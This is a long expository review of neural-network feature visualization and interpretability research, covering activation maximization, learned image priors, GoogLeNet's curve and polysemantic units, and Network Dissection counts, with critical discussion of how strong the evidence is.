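The Google researchers who introduced jitter are better known for DeepDream, a program that exaggerates whatever a network detects in an image. It alters a starting image, often a photograph, to maximize the activity of a whole layer. DeepDream became popular in 2015 as a way to make surreal art.

Mahendran and Vedaldi made similar images, which they call caricatures. The search starts from the photograph and maximizes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, where each unit's weight is its activation for the original photograph. If three units respond to the photograph with 5, 1 and 0, the search maximizes 5*a*₁ + *a*₂.

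They applied this to VGG-M with a photograph of a red fox. The first layers only made the colors stronger. Conv2 emphasized long lines, conv4 round shapes and conv5 the fox's head. The fully connected layers added new fox heads to the background. The sequence resembles the feature hierarchy but is weak evidence for it, because a caricature describes a layer's response to one photograph, and the head in the conv5 image was already there. The added heads are stronger evidence, since the photograph had none in those places, but they come from the combined activity of many units and do not show that any single unit detects a head.

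### Several images for one unit

Yosinski and colleagues released a toolbox alongside their regularizers. According to *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a user can feed in an image or video and watch how a layer's units respond. The toolbox also shows images synthesized for a unit, which the user can compare with the training photographs that activate that unit most.

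The synthesized images include several runs of the same search. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says that the results depend heavily on the starting image, whereas Erhan and colleagues mostly got the same pattern from different random starts. Nguyen and colleagues used this dependence deliberately. Their multifaceted visualization chooses starting images that should lead to the different things a unit detects:

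1. Collect photographs that activate the unit. For a category output, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that category. For a hidden unit, they are the 1,000 validation photographs, or patches of them, that activate it most.
2. Record a layer's output for each photograph and reduce it to a point on a plane, so that similar photographs lie close together.
3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
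4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximization from each of these blurry averages instead of from noise.

For the "bell pepper" output, the method produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, and for "movie theater", it produced images of the rows of seats inside and the facade outside. Images for units in the first two convolutional layers showed no noticeable variety. From conv3 upward, the images for a single unit differed first in rotation and color, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the kind of object. This fits the idea that deeper units respond to a wider range of inputs, although Nguyen and colleagues picked the examples by hand and fixed the number of clusters in advance.

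The fully connected layers between conv5 and the category outputs did not fit the hierarchy. The visualization of one fc6 unit looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that activated the unit most included both, along with sharks and whales, so it might detect "something underwater". But it also responded to bells, human faces and trucks, and the search produced something like a turtle with goggles even when it started from those images. The unit may be polysemantic, or it may detect a round outline like that of goggles. Nguyen and colleagues tried a deconvnet and a heatmap method on the photographs, but neither showed which explanation was right.

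Nguyen and colleagues also argued that their more coherent images show that networks learn the overall structure of objects. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* had instead suggested that networks learn only a few distinctive colors and textures per category. The new images are weak evidence on this point because, as they acknowledge, some of the layout may come from the averaged photographs.

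Tests of how the starting image affects the result were mixed. When the search started from a photograph of ostriches on a plain, it kept the type of scene but changed the number of birds. When it started from a stuffed pepper, it produced a whole pepper. The network clearly influenced the object in these cases, but the setting could still come from the photograph. Another regularizer updates the center of the image more than the edges, so a single object in the middle is partly a product of the method.

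### Learned image priors

A penalty such as total variation captures only a little of what makes a photograph look natural. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) instead trained a second network to turn a layer's output back into the photograph, and that network implicitly learned what photographs look like.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used such a network, called a generator, for activation maximization. Their generator *G* takes a code of 4,096 numbers and draws an image. During training, the codes were the outputs of CaffeNet's fc6 for real photographs. The generator's images had to resemble the original photographs, produce similar features in CaffeNet, and fool another network that was learning to tell them from real ones. To visualize a unit, the search then changes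 the code instead of the pixels:

*y*\* = argmax [ *a*(*G*(*y*)) − λ‖*y*‖ ]

Each step redraws the whole image, so distant pixels can change together. The results were much more realistic than earlier ones and often showed one whole object, such as a table lamp. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even the output layer captures the overall structure of objects.

As mentioned earlier, some of that structure may come from the generator instead. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives a formula that makes the problem precise. It describes activation maximization for a category *c* as a series of steps of the form

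*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* + ε₁∇ log *p*(*c* | *x*) + ε₂∇ log *p*(*x*) + noise

Here *p*(*c* | *x*) is the network's probability for the category, *p*(*x*) is the prior, or how likely *x* is as a natural image, ∇ is the gradient, and ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of each contribution. An unregularized search sets ε₂ to zero. With a strong prior, a dog in the image may have legs because legs raise the network's score, or because dogs in photographs usually have legs.

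One of the 2016 experiments strengthens this objection. Nguyen and colleagues visualized the same network with generators trained on different layers of CaffeNet. Generators for convolutional layers mostly produced repeated fragments, while those for fully connected layers produced coherent objects. Since the network was the same, the generator must have caused the difference. The researchers also chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was.

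In reply, they point to the blurry, cut-up and wrongly colored images mentioned earlier, which the same generator produced from three copies of CaffeNet, one for each kind of alteration. Each copy was trained on 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs and 1,000 categories of altered versions of the same photographs. The images for the altered categories showed the alteration, while those for the ordinary categories often looked normal.

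Nguyen and colleagues also studied categories whose generated images showed patches of texture instead of a whole object. They suspected that this happened because few of the training photographs showed the object in a standard view (2% for school bus and 4% for Irish terrier, compared with 31% for table lamp). They moved the standard views from five such categories into five new categories and trained a network on all 1,005. The images generated for the new categories showed a complete school bus and a standing terrier.

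These experiments show that the network strongly influences the images and that the generator does not force everything to look natural. They don't show where each detail of an ordinary image comes from. If the network and the generator both learned from normal photographs of lamps, a lamp's base could come from either. For hidden units, the generator's images often agreed with those from multifaceted visualization, which is useful support because that method uses a different prior. But the generator can also fail to draw what a unit detects, and it drew human and animal faces poorly.

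The generator also worked less well for other architectures. Image quality fell from CaffeNet to GoogLeNet and again to ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 had a higher top-5 accuracy than GoogLeNet (93.3% against 88.9%). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator suits networks similar to CaffeNet, or that gradients travel less well through deeper networks. But better-trained versions of CaffeNet gave clearer images, so image quality may be useful for comparing versions of the same network.

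### FeatureVis

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) compared four architectures directly. Its software library, FeatureVis, includes methods that cover parts of a photograph and measure the effect, methods that trace an activation back to the pixels, as deconvnets do, and methods that synthesize an image by optimization. Only activation maximization, which belongs to the last group, describes a unit without reference to a particular photograph.

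Grün and colleagues compared AlexNet (41.8% top-1 error), GoogLeNet (34.2%), VGG-16 (28.5%) and ResNet-101 (23.4%), a deeper relative of ResNet-50. They used guided backpropagation on two photographs, of a wombat and a space shuttle, that all four networks classified correctly. They observed that the networks with lower errors gave more sharply focused visualizations, most clearly for the shuttle.

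Each of the eight pictures is based on a single input, so they can't show that ResNet-101's features are better or more object-like than AlexNet's. Nie and colleagues also later found that guided backpropagation, among other methods, partly redraws the photograph, so the sharper pictures may reflect how finely a network samples its input. For example, AlexNet's first filters move four pixels at a time, while VGG-16's move one.

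## GoogLeNet described layer by layer, 2017 to 2020

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made detailed images of GoogLeNet's units without a learned image prior. They published an image for every channel from module 3a to module 5b and described what each layer seemed to detect. In 2020, some of the same researchers began Circuits, a series of articles that used other methods, including reading the network's weights, to test what single units detect.

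Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shared the concern that a learned prior can add its own details. They placed all regularizers on a scale from no regularization to choosing photographs from a dataset, with their own method in the middle.

### Waves instead of pixels

Some of the noise in unregularized images seems to come from the network's design. When the computer works backwards through a pooling layer, or through a filter that moves several pixels at a time, some pixels receive a larger gradient than their neighbors, in a checkerboard pattern. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert changed which numbers the search adjusts instead of blurring the pattern away.

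Any image is a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and its Fourier coefficients are the strengths of those waves. In photographs, the coarse waves are much stronger than the fine ones. The search therefore adjusts one number per wave and multiplies it by a factor, larger for coarse waves, before drawing the image.

Suppose the factor is 10 for a coarse wave and 1 for a fine one, and that strengthening either wave would raise the activation equally. A search over pixels would strengthen both at the same rate. In the new numbers, the coarse wave's gradient is 10 times larger, so its number moves 10 times as far, and the factor then multiplies the change by 10 again. The coarse wave grows 100 times as fast. (This applies to the simple steps described earlier. The team used an optimizer called Adam, which adapts the step size for each number, so the ratio would be closer to 10.)

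Fine detail can still appear if the gradient keeps pushing toward it. Unlike a penalty, the new numbers do not change which images activate the unit most, though they can change which of several good images the search reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. The images kept improving over very long runs, which suggests that an ordinary search is mainly slow. But with every other regularizer off, the method still seemed to reduce noise.

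They treated color in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. They measured these correlations in the training images and switched to three new numbers that vary independently. With only red and green, equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the conversion would be

red = *z*₁  
green = 0.8*z*₁ + 0.6*z*₂

Changing *z*₁ moves both colors together, as in a typical photograph, and *z*₂ controls how far green departs from red.

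At every step, the computer also transforms the image at random:

1. Add a border of 16 pixels.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by up to 5 degrees in either direction.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the border.

A pattern remains after the 2,560 steps only if it activates the unit at slightly different positions, sizes and angles, which suppresses noise more broadly than jitter alone. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought the new numbers made the images "a lot better" and the transformations improved them further. They judged this by eye, as in earlier work, and warned that the methods are hard to compare fairly because each needs its own settings.

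### Rewarding differences between images

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert synthesized several images at once to find out what else activates a unit, adding a diversity term that favors images that differ from one another. Unlike multifaceted visualization, this approach needs no photographs.

For each image, the computer first makes a table *G*, called a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

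*G*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*, *y*) · *a*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*, *y*)

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*, *y*) is the output of channel *i* at position (*x*, *y*), so an entry is large if both channels are active in the same places. The diversity term is

*D* = − Σ<sub>*p*</sub> Σ<sub>*q*≠*p*</sub> cos(*G*<sub>*p*</sub>, *G*<sub>*q*</sub>)

where *p* and *q* stand for two of the images. The cosine treats each table as a list of numbers and equals 1 if the two lists are proportional.

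In a layer with two channels and two positions, suppose one image makes both channels output 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so all four entries of *G* are 1. Moving the same pattern to the right leaves *G* unchanged, so the cosine between the two versions of *G* is 1. In a third image, the first channel outputs 1 only on the left and the second outputs 1 only on the right. Its *G* has entries 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the cosine with the first image's *G* is 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of features, but not the same combination in a new position.

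The diverse images sometimes changed the label a viewer would give a unit. The single image for unit 143 in module 4a (written 4a:143) shows eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head, so a viewer would have called the unit a detector of a body part. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that the unit mostly detects fur texture. Its natural exemplars were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur. The diverse images for 5a:9 showed several kinds of balls, which does fit a single object label.

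The diversity term can also mislead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that it could add unrelated details, such as eyes, just to make the images differ. It also mixed types that a person would separate, such as soccer balls and golf balls. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues asked how different the images should be and by which measure, but had no answer.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that even a genuine example can mislead by showing only one facet of a feature. Photographs have the advantage of covering the whole range from weak to strong activation. The three researchers expected feature visualization to need other tools and said it would never be fully satisfactory alone.

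### From textures to collages

Google Research's announcement of the article *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a hierarchy of edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. Edges appear in the three ordinary convolutional layers before module 3a. The article's appendix describes the nine modules from 3a onward.

| Module | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | Textures | – |
| 3b | More complex textures, still very local | – |
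| 4a | Much more complex patterns, some parts of objects | Bookshelves, dog eyes, text |
| 4b | Parts of objects, with more context | Billiard balls, trees in front of sky and ground |
| 4c | Objects and scenes | Wheels, palm trees, houses, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | Particular kinds of animal parts; some units with unrelated meanings | Dog snouts, snake heads |
| 4e | Particular animal species, complex textures, units with several meanings | Turtle shells, cat fur, cauliflower |
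| 5a | Images harder to interpret, but often specific concepts | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| 5b | "Mostly nonsensical collages" | – |

GoogLeNet roughly follows the usual hierarchy up to 4d. According to the appendix, units in the last module, 5b, don't seem to represent particularly meaningful ideas, although the usual hierarchy would place the clearest objects there. Texture detectors also still appear as late as 4e. This evidence suggests that object-like units in GoogLeNet are easiest to find well before the end of the network.

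The appendix shows every channel in these modules, whereas Zeiler and Fergus printed a random subset, so a reader can check whether the named examples are typical. But Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not count how many channels fit each description.

How the images were made may also have affected the labels. Most images maximize a whole channel, which rewards the unit's pattern at every position. Units in 3a respond to small patches, so their images show a small pattern repeated throughout. Repeated curves can look like a texture, even if the unit detects a single curve. The appendix describes module 3b only in terms of textures, but the module turned out to contain some of the best-studied shape detectors in any network.

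### Testing the curve detectors

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits series, in which a circuit is a group of units and the weights connecting them. Olah was at OpenAI by then. In the articles, GoogLeNet is called InceptionV1.

One of Olah and colleagues' main examples was a family of ten units in 3b that seem to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves facing a different direction. They chose this family because researchers widely accept edge detectors but disagree about more complex features, and curves lie between the two. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) then examined the family in detail.

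| Evidence | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | Curves every time, even with a diversity term | The units detect something that merely accompanies curves in photographs |
| Natural exemplars and weaker photographs | The strongest activations reliably come from curves facing the expected way | A second kind of photograph often activates the units strongly |
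| Tuning curves from rotated photographs | As one unit's activation falls, the next one's rises | The ten units detect unrelated things |
| Drawn curves and angles | Strong responses to plain curves, weaker ones to angles | The units need a familiar object, or respond equally to any shape at the right angle |
| Weights into the units | Earlier curve detectors, arranged along a curve | The units have a second major cause of activation |
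| Weights out of the units | Later detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces use them | The network uses the units for something unrelated to curves |
| Hand-written replacements | Responses similar to the originals | The explanation leaves out an essential step |

Many of the photographs that most activated unit 3b:379 showed clocks, which could have misled Cammarata and colleagues about what the unit detects if they had looked only at photographs. But the unit also responded to simple drawings of curves, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. These drawings contained no clocks, so a whole clock face can't be necessary to activate the unit.

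To measure the tuning curves, the team gradually rotated photographs that activated a unit. Each unit responded most strongly near its preferred direction, and the ten units together covered nearly the full circle. In separate tests with drawings, changing the color or filling in the shape made little difference.

Nick Cammarata also looked beyond the strongest activations by sorting more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated 3b:379. He labeled each photograph as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing the wrong way or an unrelated image. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Strong activations came from good curves, weaker ones from imperfect curves, and the most negative values (before the network replaced them with zero) from curves facing the wrong way.

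The results for weak activations are less clear. Unit 3b:379 is active for only 11% of cases in the dataset, and usually only weakly. Most images that activate it weakly are not labeled as curves, and most images labeled as curves activate it weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues argued that counting images gives weak activations too much importance, so they measured how much each group of images contributes to the unit's average output. For example, if 90 images each give an activation of 1 and three images each give 30, those three are about 3% of the images but provide half of the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

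Cammarata and colleagues attributed the remaining 45% to labeling errors and noise. To check the labels, they multiplied the activations of the units in 3a by their weights to 3b:379 and synthesized an image from the result. These images showed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had labeled as unrelated. The images are helpful but not fully independent evidence, because many of the important units in 3a detect lines and curves themselves and could make a faint curve look clearer than it is. In addition, all the labels came from Cammarata, one of the study's authors.

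The weights provide evidence that does not depend on the choice of test images. Each connection between an earlier curve detector and one in 3b is a 5 × 5 grid of weights. If the two units respond most strongly to similar directions, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later unit adds up short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one. If they respond most strongly to opposite directions, the weights along the curve are negative. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second mechanism, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights. To simplify the calculation, they ignored one step in which the network replaces negative numbers with zero.

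If this account of the weights is right, a person should be able to use it to build a curve detector. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this by setting the weights of a small network by hand. Its units responded to drawn curves much as GoogLeNet's did, across a range of radii and directions. The published comparison uses drawings, so it doesn't show that the two sets of units would respond similarly to photographs.

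Together, these tests provide strong evidence that the units detect curves, much stronger than the synthetic images alone. They also showed that barely visible changes in a drawn curve could change a unit's activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the images do not show.

The labels become less certain in the next module, 4a. Unit 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward curves that also responds at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a tilted-circle detector. They described 4a as a transition between abstract shapes and real objects, where choosing a label is partly a matter of judgment.

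### Dog heads and cars

Curve detectors are evidence for the early part of the hierarchy, in which units combine edges and lines into larger shapes. For later layers, the important question is whether a unit detects an object or just a texture or a few parts that usually come with it. Olah and colleagues thought some of the disagreement about neural networks came from a lack of clear language for this difference.

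The best evidence on late layers in "Zoom In" (2020) is a circuit that detects dog heads. The paper traces the circuit across four layers and finds separate groups of units for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each group suppresses the other, and later units combine the two, so they respond to a head facing either way. Some units in the circuit detect a head together with a neck, and the weights increase their activation only if the head is on the correct side of the neck.

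The synthetic images alone can't rule out that the network detects dogs from any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images often showed animal parts in scrambled arrangements, and Olah and colleagues called the geometry in their own image of a dog-head unit impossible. Yet the weights suggest that position matters to some units. Olah and colleagues planned to check this account by editing the weights, but had not done so when they published *Zoom In*. Some information about the parts also reaches the later units through direct connections that bypass the left and right groups.

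Unit 4c:447, which detects cars, is a simpler example. Its weights favor windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and OpenAI identified its main inputs as a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). The hierarchy predicts this progression from parts to an object, but not what happens in the next layer.

### Polysemantic units

The network spreads the car feature over several units in the next layer, many of which mainly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another unit that detects only cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

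Suppose one unit responds to dogs and cars, and another responds to birds and cars. A car activates both units, while a dog or a bird activates only one, so the next layer can identify a car unless dogs and birds often appear together. Two units can thus represent three things, but a visualization of either unit alone would not show a viewer how to label it correctly.

Unit 4e:55 is the best-known example of a polysemantic unit. Its diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars, and Olah and colleagues later described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether it detected something cats and cars share, but its images separately showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Similarly, the turtle-shell unit in 4e also responds to fretted instruments. Another unit in 4e responds to satellite dishes and sombreros, though these have similar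 shapes.

Unit 4e:55 does not fit well in a hierarchy that gives each unit one label. "Cat detector" and "car detector" are both incomplete, and "object detector" hides that the objects are unrelated. Polysemantic units like this one also make circuits hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, that one connection could represent 25 different relationships.

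Olah and colleagues responded by defining a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest case. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already combined a unit for black-and-white images with a unit for mosaics and obtained black-and-white mosaics. They also visualized random directions, which often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units. This result falls between the two conflicting findings on random combinations of units described earlier.

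The hierarchy could still hold for directions, which are combinations of units, since a layer might contain a clean car feature even if no single unit does. A catalog of single-unit images would then be incomplete evidence for the hierarchy. In 2017 the researchers said they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

### The same features in other networks

Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks in general: that features are the basic units of a network and people can understand them, that people can also understand the circuits connecting those features, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all three speculative. As a precedent, they cited three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

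"Zoom In" describes the evidence for its third claim, universality, as "anecdotal". It shows two families of early features in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 (a 19-layer version of VGG) and ResNetV2-50 (a later version of ResNet-50). One family is curve detectors. The other is high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. The paper also reports a couple of early features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

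*Zoom In* mainly supports this with images that look alike. Olah and colleagues themselves noted that similar images, or even similar activations, don't prove that two units detect the same thing. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs.

A later article in the series, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), adds evidence from the weights for the second family. GoogLeNet has 15 of these units in module 3a, about 33% of the way through the network. Similar units appear at 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and at 33% in InceptionV4, a GoogLeNet successor. The ResNet units come from inside a block, so earlier signals added by a shortcut do not complicate their images. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, another successor, the weights combine inputs for fine detail with inputs for smooth areas, as in GoogLeNet.

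This is good evidence that one unexpected early feature forms in several architectures, but it does not extend to late layers, where the hierarchy claim is most in doubt. Olah and colleagues suspected that universality is true, but said more work was needed to establish whether these early features are typical or exceptional.

### Why GoogLeNet dominates the evidence

Researchers have concentrated on GoogLeNet largely because each study builds on earlier ones. To understand a unit in one layer, a researcher needs to know what the units in the previous layer detect. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. Most of that work would not carry over to another network, where the units are numbered differently and have different inputs and weights.

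The researchers also already had tools and images for GoogLeNet. Mordvintsev, Olah and Schubert released their code as a library called Lucid, along with the full set of images. In 2020, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with images of the units in several vision networks. The announcement gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another. OpenAI compared them to the few species that biologists study most. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* lists AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet v2 among them.

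According to InfoQ (2020), Microscope shows synthetic images for each unit, photographs that strongly activate it, and plots of its responses to families of artificial images. Visualizing a whole network can take hundreds of hours of computing on graphics processors, so the site let researchers study other networks with much less computing, though the detailed studies of weights still concentrated on GoogLeNet. The site also gave researchers a common way to refer to units, which was useful even for GoogLeNet because several trained versions were in use.

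Readable images may be another reason, although early results for GoogLeNet were not encouraging either. *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) applied an older method to three networks and found the units of VGG-16 much harder to interpret than those of VGG-S, which has only five convolutional layers. Images for GoogLeNet's module 4c had more detail than those for VGG-S but looked more "psychedelic and unreal", with random details near the edges. A year later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method produced clearer images for GoogLeNet, but they had developed and demonstrated it on that network, and later researchers found that it often failed on deeper ones.

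## Checking the hierarchy with labeled images and in ResNet, 2017 to 2026

Zeiler and Fergus, and later Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, described what each layer detects without counting how many units fit each description. Counting requires a rule for deciding what a unit detects, and *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proposed one that a computer can apply to every unit in a network. The rule compares a unit's activations with photographs in which people have marked objects, textures and other concepts. It grades units on photographs, not on synthesized images, so a high score doesn't show that a unit's feature visualization is accurate.

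Paid online workers had already labeled units by hand for *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They described the units of two networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. The ImageNet network had more units for parts of objects, with the most around the fourth convolutional layer. The Places network had more units for whole objects, although it was trained without object labels. Hand labeling takes too long for networks with many thousands of units.

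### From an activation map to a label

Bau and colleagues merged several labeled collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. For each unit, the method works as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's output at every position.
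2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge each grid of outputs to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, calculate how well the marked pixels match the labeled ones.
5. Give the unit the best-matching label, and count it as a detector if the match exceeds 0.04.

The measure in step 4 is intersection over union, or IoU:

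IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

*M* is the set of marked pixels in an image, and *L* is the set of pixels labeled with the concept. The sums run over all images that have any label of the same type as the concept, such as any object label.

Suppose the unit marks 60 pixels, the concept covers 100, and 8 pixels are in both. Together they cover 60 + 100 − 8 = 152 pixels, so the IoU is 8/152, or 0.053. The unit passes even though 52 of the 60 pixels it marks are outside the concept and it leaves 92 of the concept's 100 pixels unmarked.

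The cutoff is lenient, but it is well above chance for small concepts. If a concept covers 0.5% of all pixels, a randomly placed region of the same size would have an expected IoU of about 0.0025. For large concepts, the cutoff can be too strict. A unit marks about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a color covers 20% of them, even a unit that responded only to that color would score at most 0.5/20, or 0.025, and fail. Counts of color detectors and object detectors are therefore not quite comparable. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the rankings are more reliable than the counts.

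A unit with a low IoU can still be useful for classifying images. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 trained on Places and found that unit 150 in its last convolutional layer matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. They then used this unit alone to separate ImageNet's two airplane categories from the other 998. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%.

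This is impressive for a single unit, but "airplane detector" may still overstate its accuracy. If the unit were 85.6% accurate on both airplane and non-airplane images, then in a set with one image from each of the 1,000 categories, it would detect about 1.7 of the two airplanes on average and produce about 144 false alarms. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes several measures that account for such errors, including the false-alarm rate, for units that had passed the 0.04 rule.

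### What the counts say about each layer

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the study, gives counts by layer for an AlexNet trained on Places. The counts come from human judgments, which the team used to check the automatic labels. Raters described each unit after viewing the image patches that activated it most, and other raters confirmed or rejected the descriptions. The table sorts the confirmed descriptions by type. Its last row gives the share of Network Dissection's labels that raters accepted for the same units.

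| Type of description | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Confirmed units, of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Automatic labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

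The trend from first to last layer supports the hierarchy. Color units fall from 63% of confirmed units to 6%, and object units rise from 4% to 59%. The middle layers fit it less well. Object units already outnumber texture units in conv3, texture units are most numerous in conv4, and part units are rare everywhere. The mix changes gradually, without a layer of textures followed by a layer of parts.

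The automatic labels are weakest for textures. Raters accepted 42% of them for texture units in conv3 and 39% in conv5, compared with 57% and 75% for object units. In some disagreements, one label named a texture and the other an object. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "windows" and the computer chose "chequered". For another, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the computer chose "crosswalk".

When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and retrained it on Places, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Of the 117 conv5 units whose labels changed, the team judged that 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 similar colors, while only 13 still detected a similar type of object. The label "dog" may therefore have been an incomplete description of some of these units even before retraining.

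The table describes a network trained on scenes, whereas most of the earlier evidence is about networks trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues found the same general trend in an ImageNet AlexNet, but with fewer detectors of high-level concepts. They suggest that recognizing a scene encourages a network to learn the several objects in it. The layers alone do not produce the hierarchy, which also depends on training with labels. Networks based on AlexNet that learned from unlabeled images, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles, had many texture detectors in conv5 but relatively few object detectors.

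The clearest step from parts to objects comes from the 2020 study of VGG-16. Units in conv5_1 matched 28 object classes and 25 parts, while those in conv5_3, two layers later, matched 51 object classes and 22 parts. However, the study's list of concepts had no textures, so a unit that detects fur could only match an animal, a part of one, a material or a color. The reference outlines also came from a computer program, whose mean IoU for objects was only 23.4%.

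Bau and colleagues then set the outputs of units in VGG-16 to zero to test whether the network used them. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. Removing those four reduced balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy on all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 of the 512 units left, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%. These results show that the units matter to the network's answers, but not whether a "house" unit detects houses or the pattern of a wall with windows, since removing it has the same effect either way.

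### Ranking the four architectures

Bau and colleagues compared networks by their number of unique detectors, which is how many different concepts the units in the last convolutional layer match. ResNet-152, which is deeper than ResNet-50, came first, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The longer version of the paper added DenseNet-161, a later design, which ranked between ResNet and VGG. They concluded that deeper architectures seem to allow more interpretable units.

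This ranking partly reflects the number of units available. ResNet-152's last convolutional block outputs 2,048 channels, compared with 256 for AlexNet. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5, the network gained many detectors, but its accuracy hardly changed. VGG-16 ranks first in unique detectors per unit. Neither ranking shows whether a typical ResNet unit is easier to understand than a typical AlexNet unit.

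Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, also complicates the comparison. Adding it to AlexNet considerably reduced the number of detectors but left accuracy about the same (50.5% with it, 50.0% without). ResNet uses it throughout and still ranked first.

### Are single units special?

A catalog of units would be arbitrary if most combinations of units matched concepts as well as single units do. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had found no difference between combinations and single units. Bau and colleagues tested whether combinations match concepts as well by rotating AlexNet's conv5, which replaces its 256 units with 256 weighted sums of them.

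A two-unit example shows how rotation can blur labels without losing information. Suppose unit *a* outputs 1 for dogs and 0 for sky, and unit *b* does the reverse. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2  
*v* = (*b* − *a*)/√2

Now *u* outputs 0.71 for both dogs and sky, so neither label fits it well. But (*u* − *v*)/√2 equals *a*, and (*u* + *v*)/√2 equals *b*, so a later layer can still separate dogs from sky.

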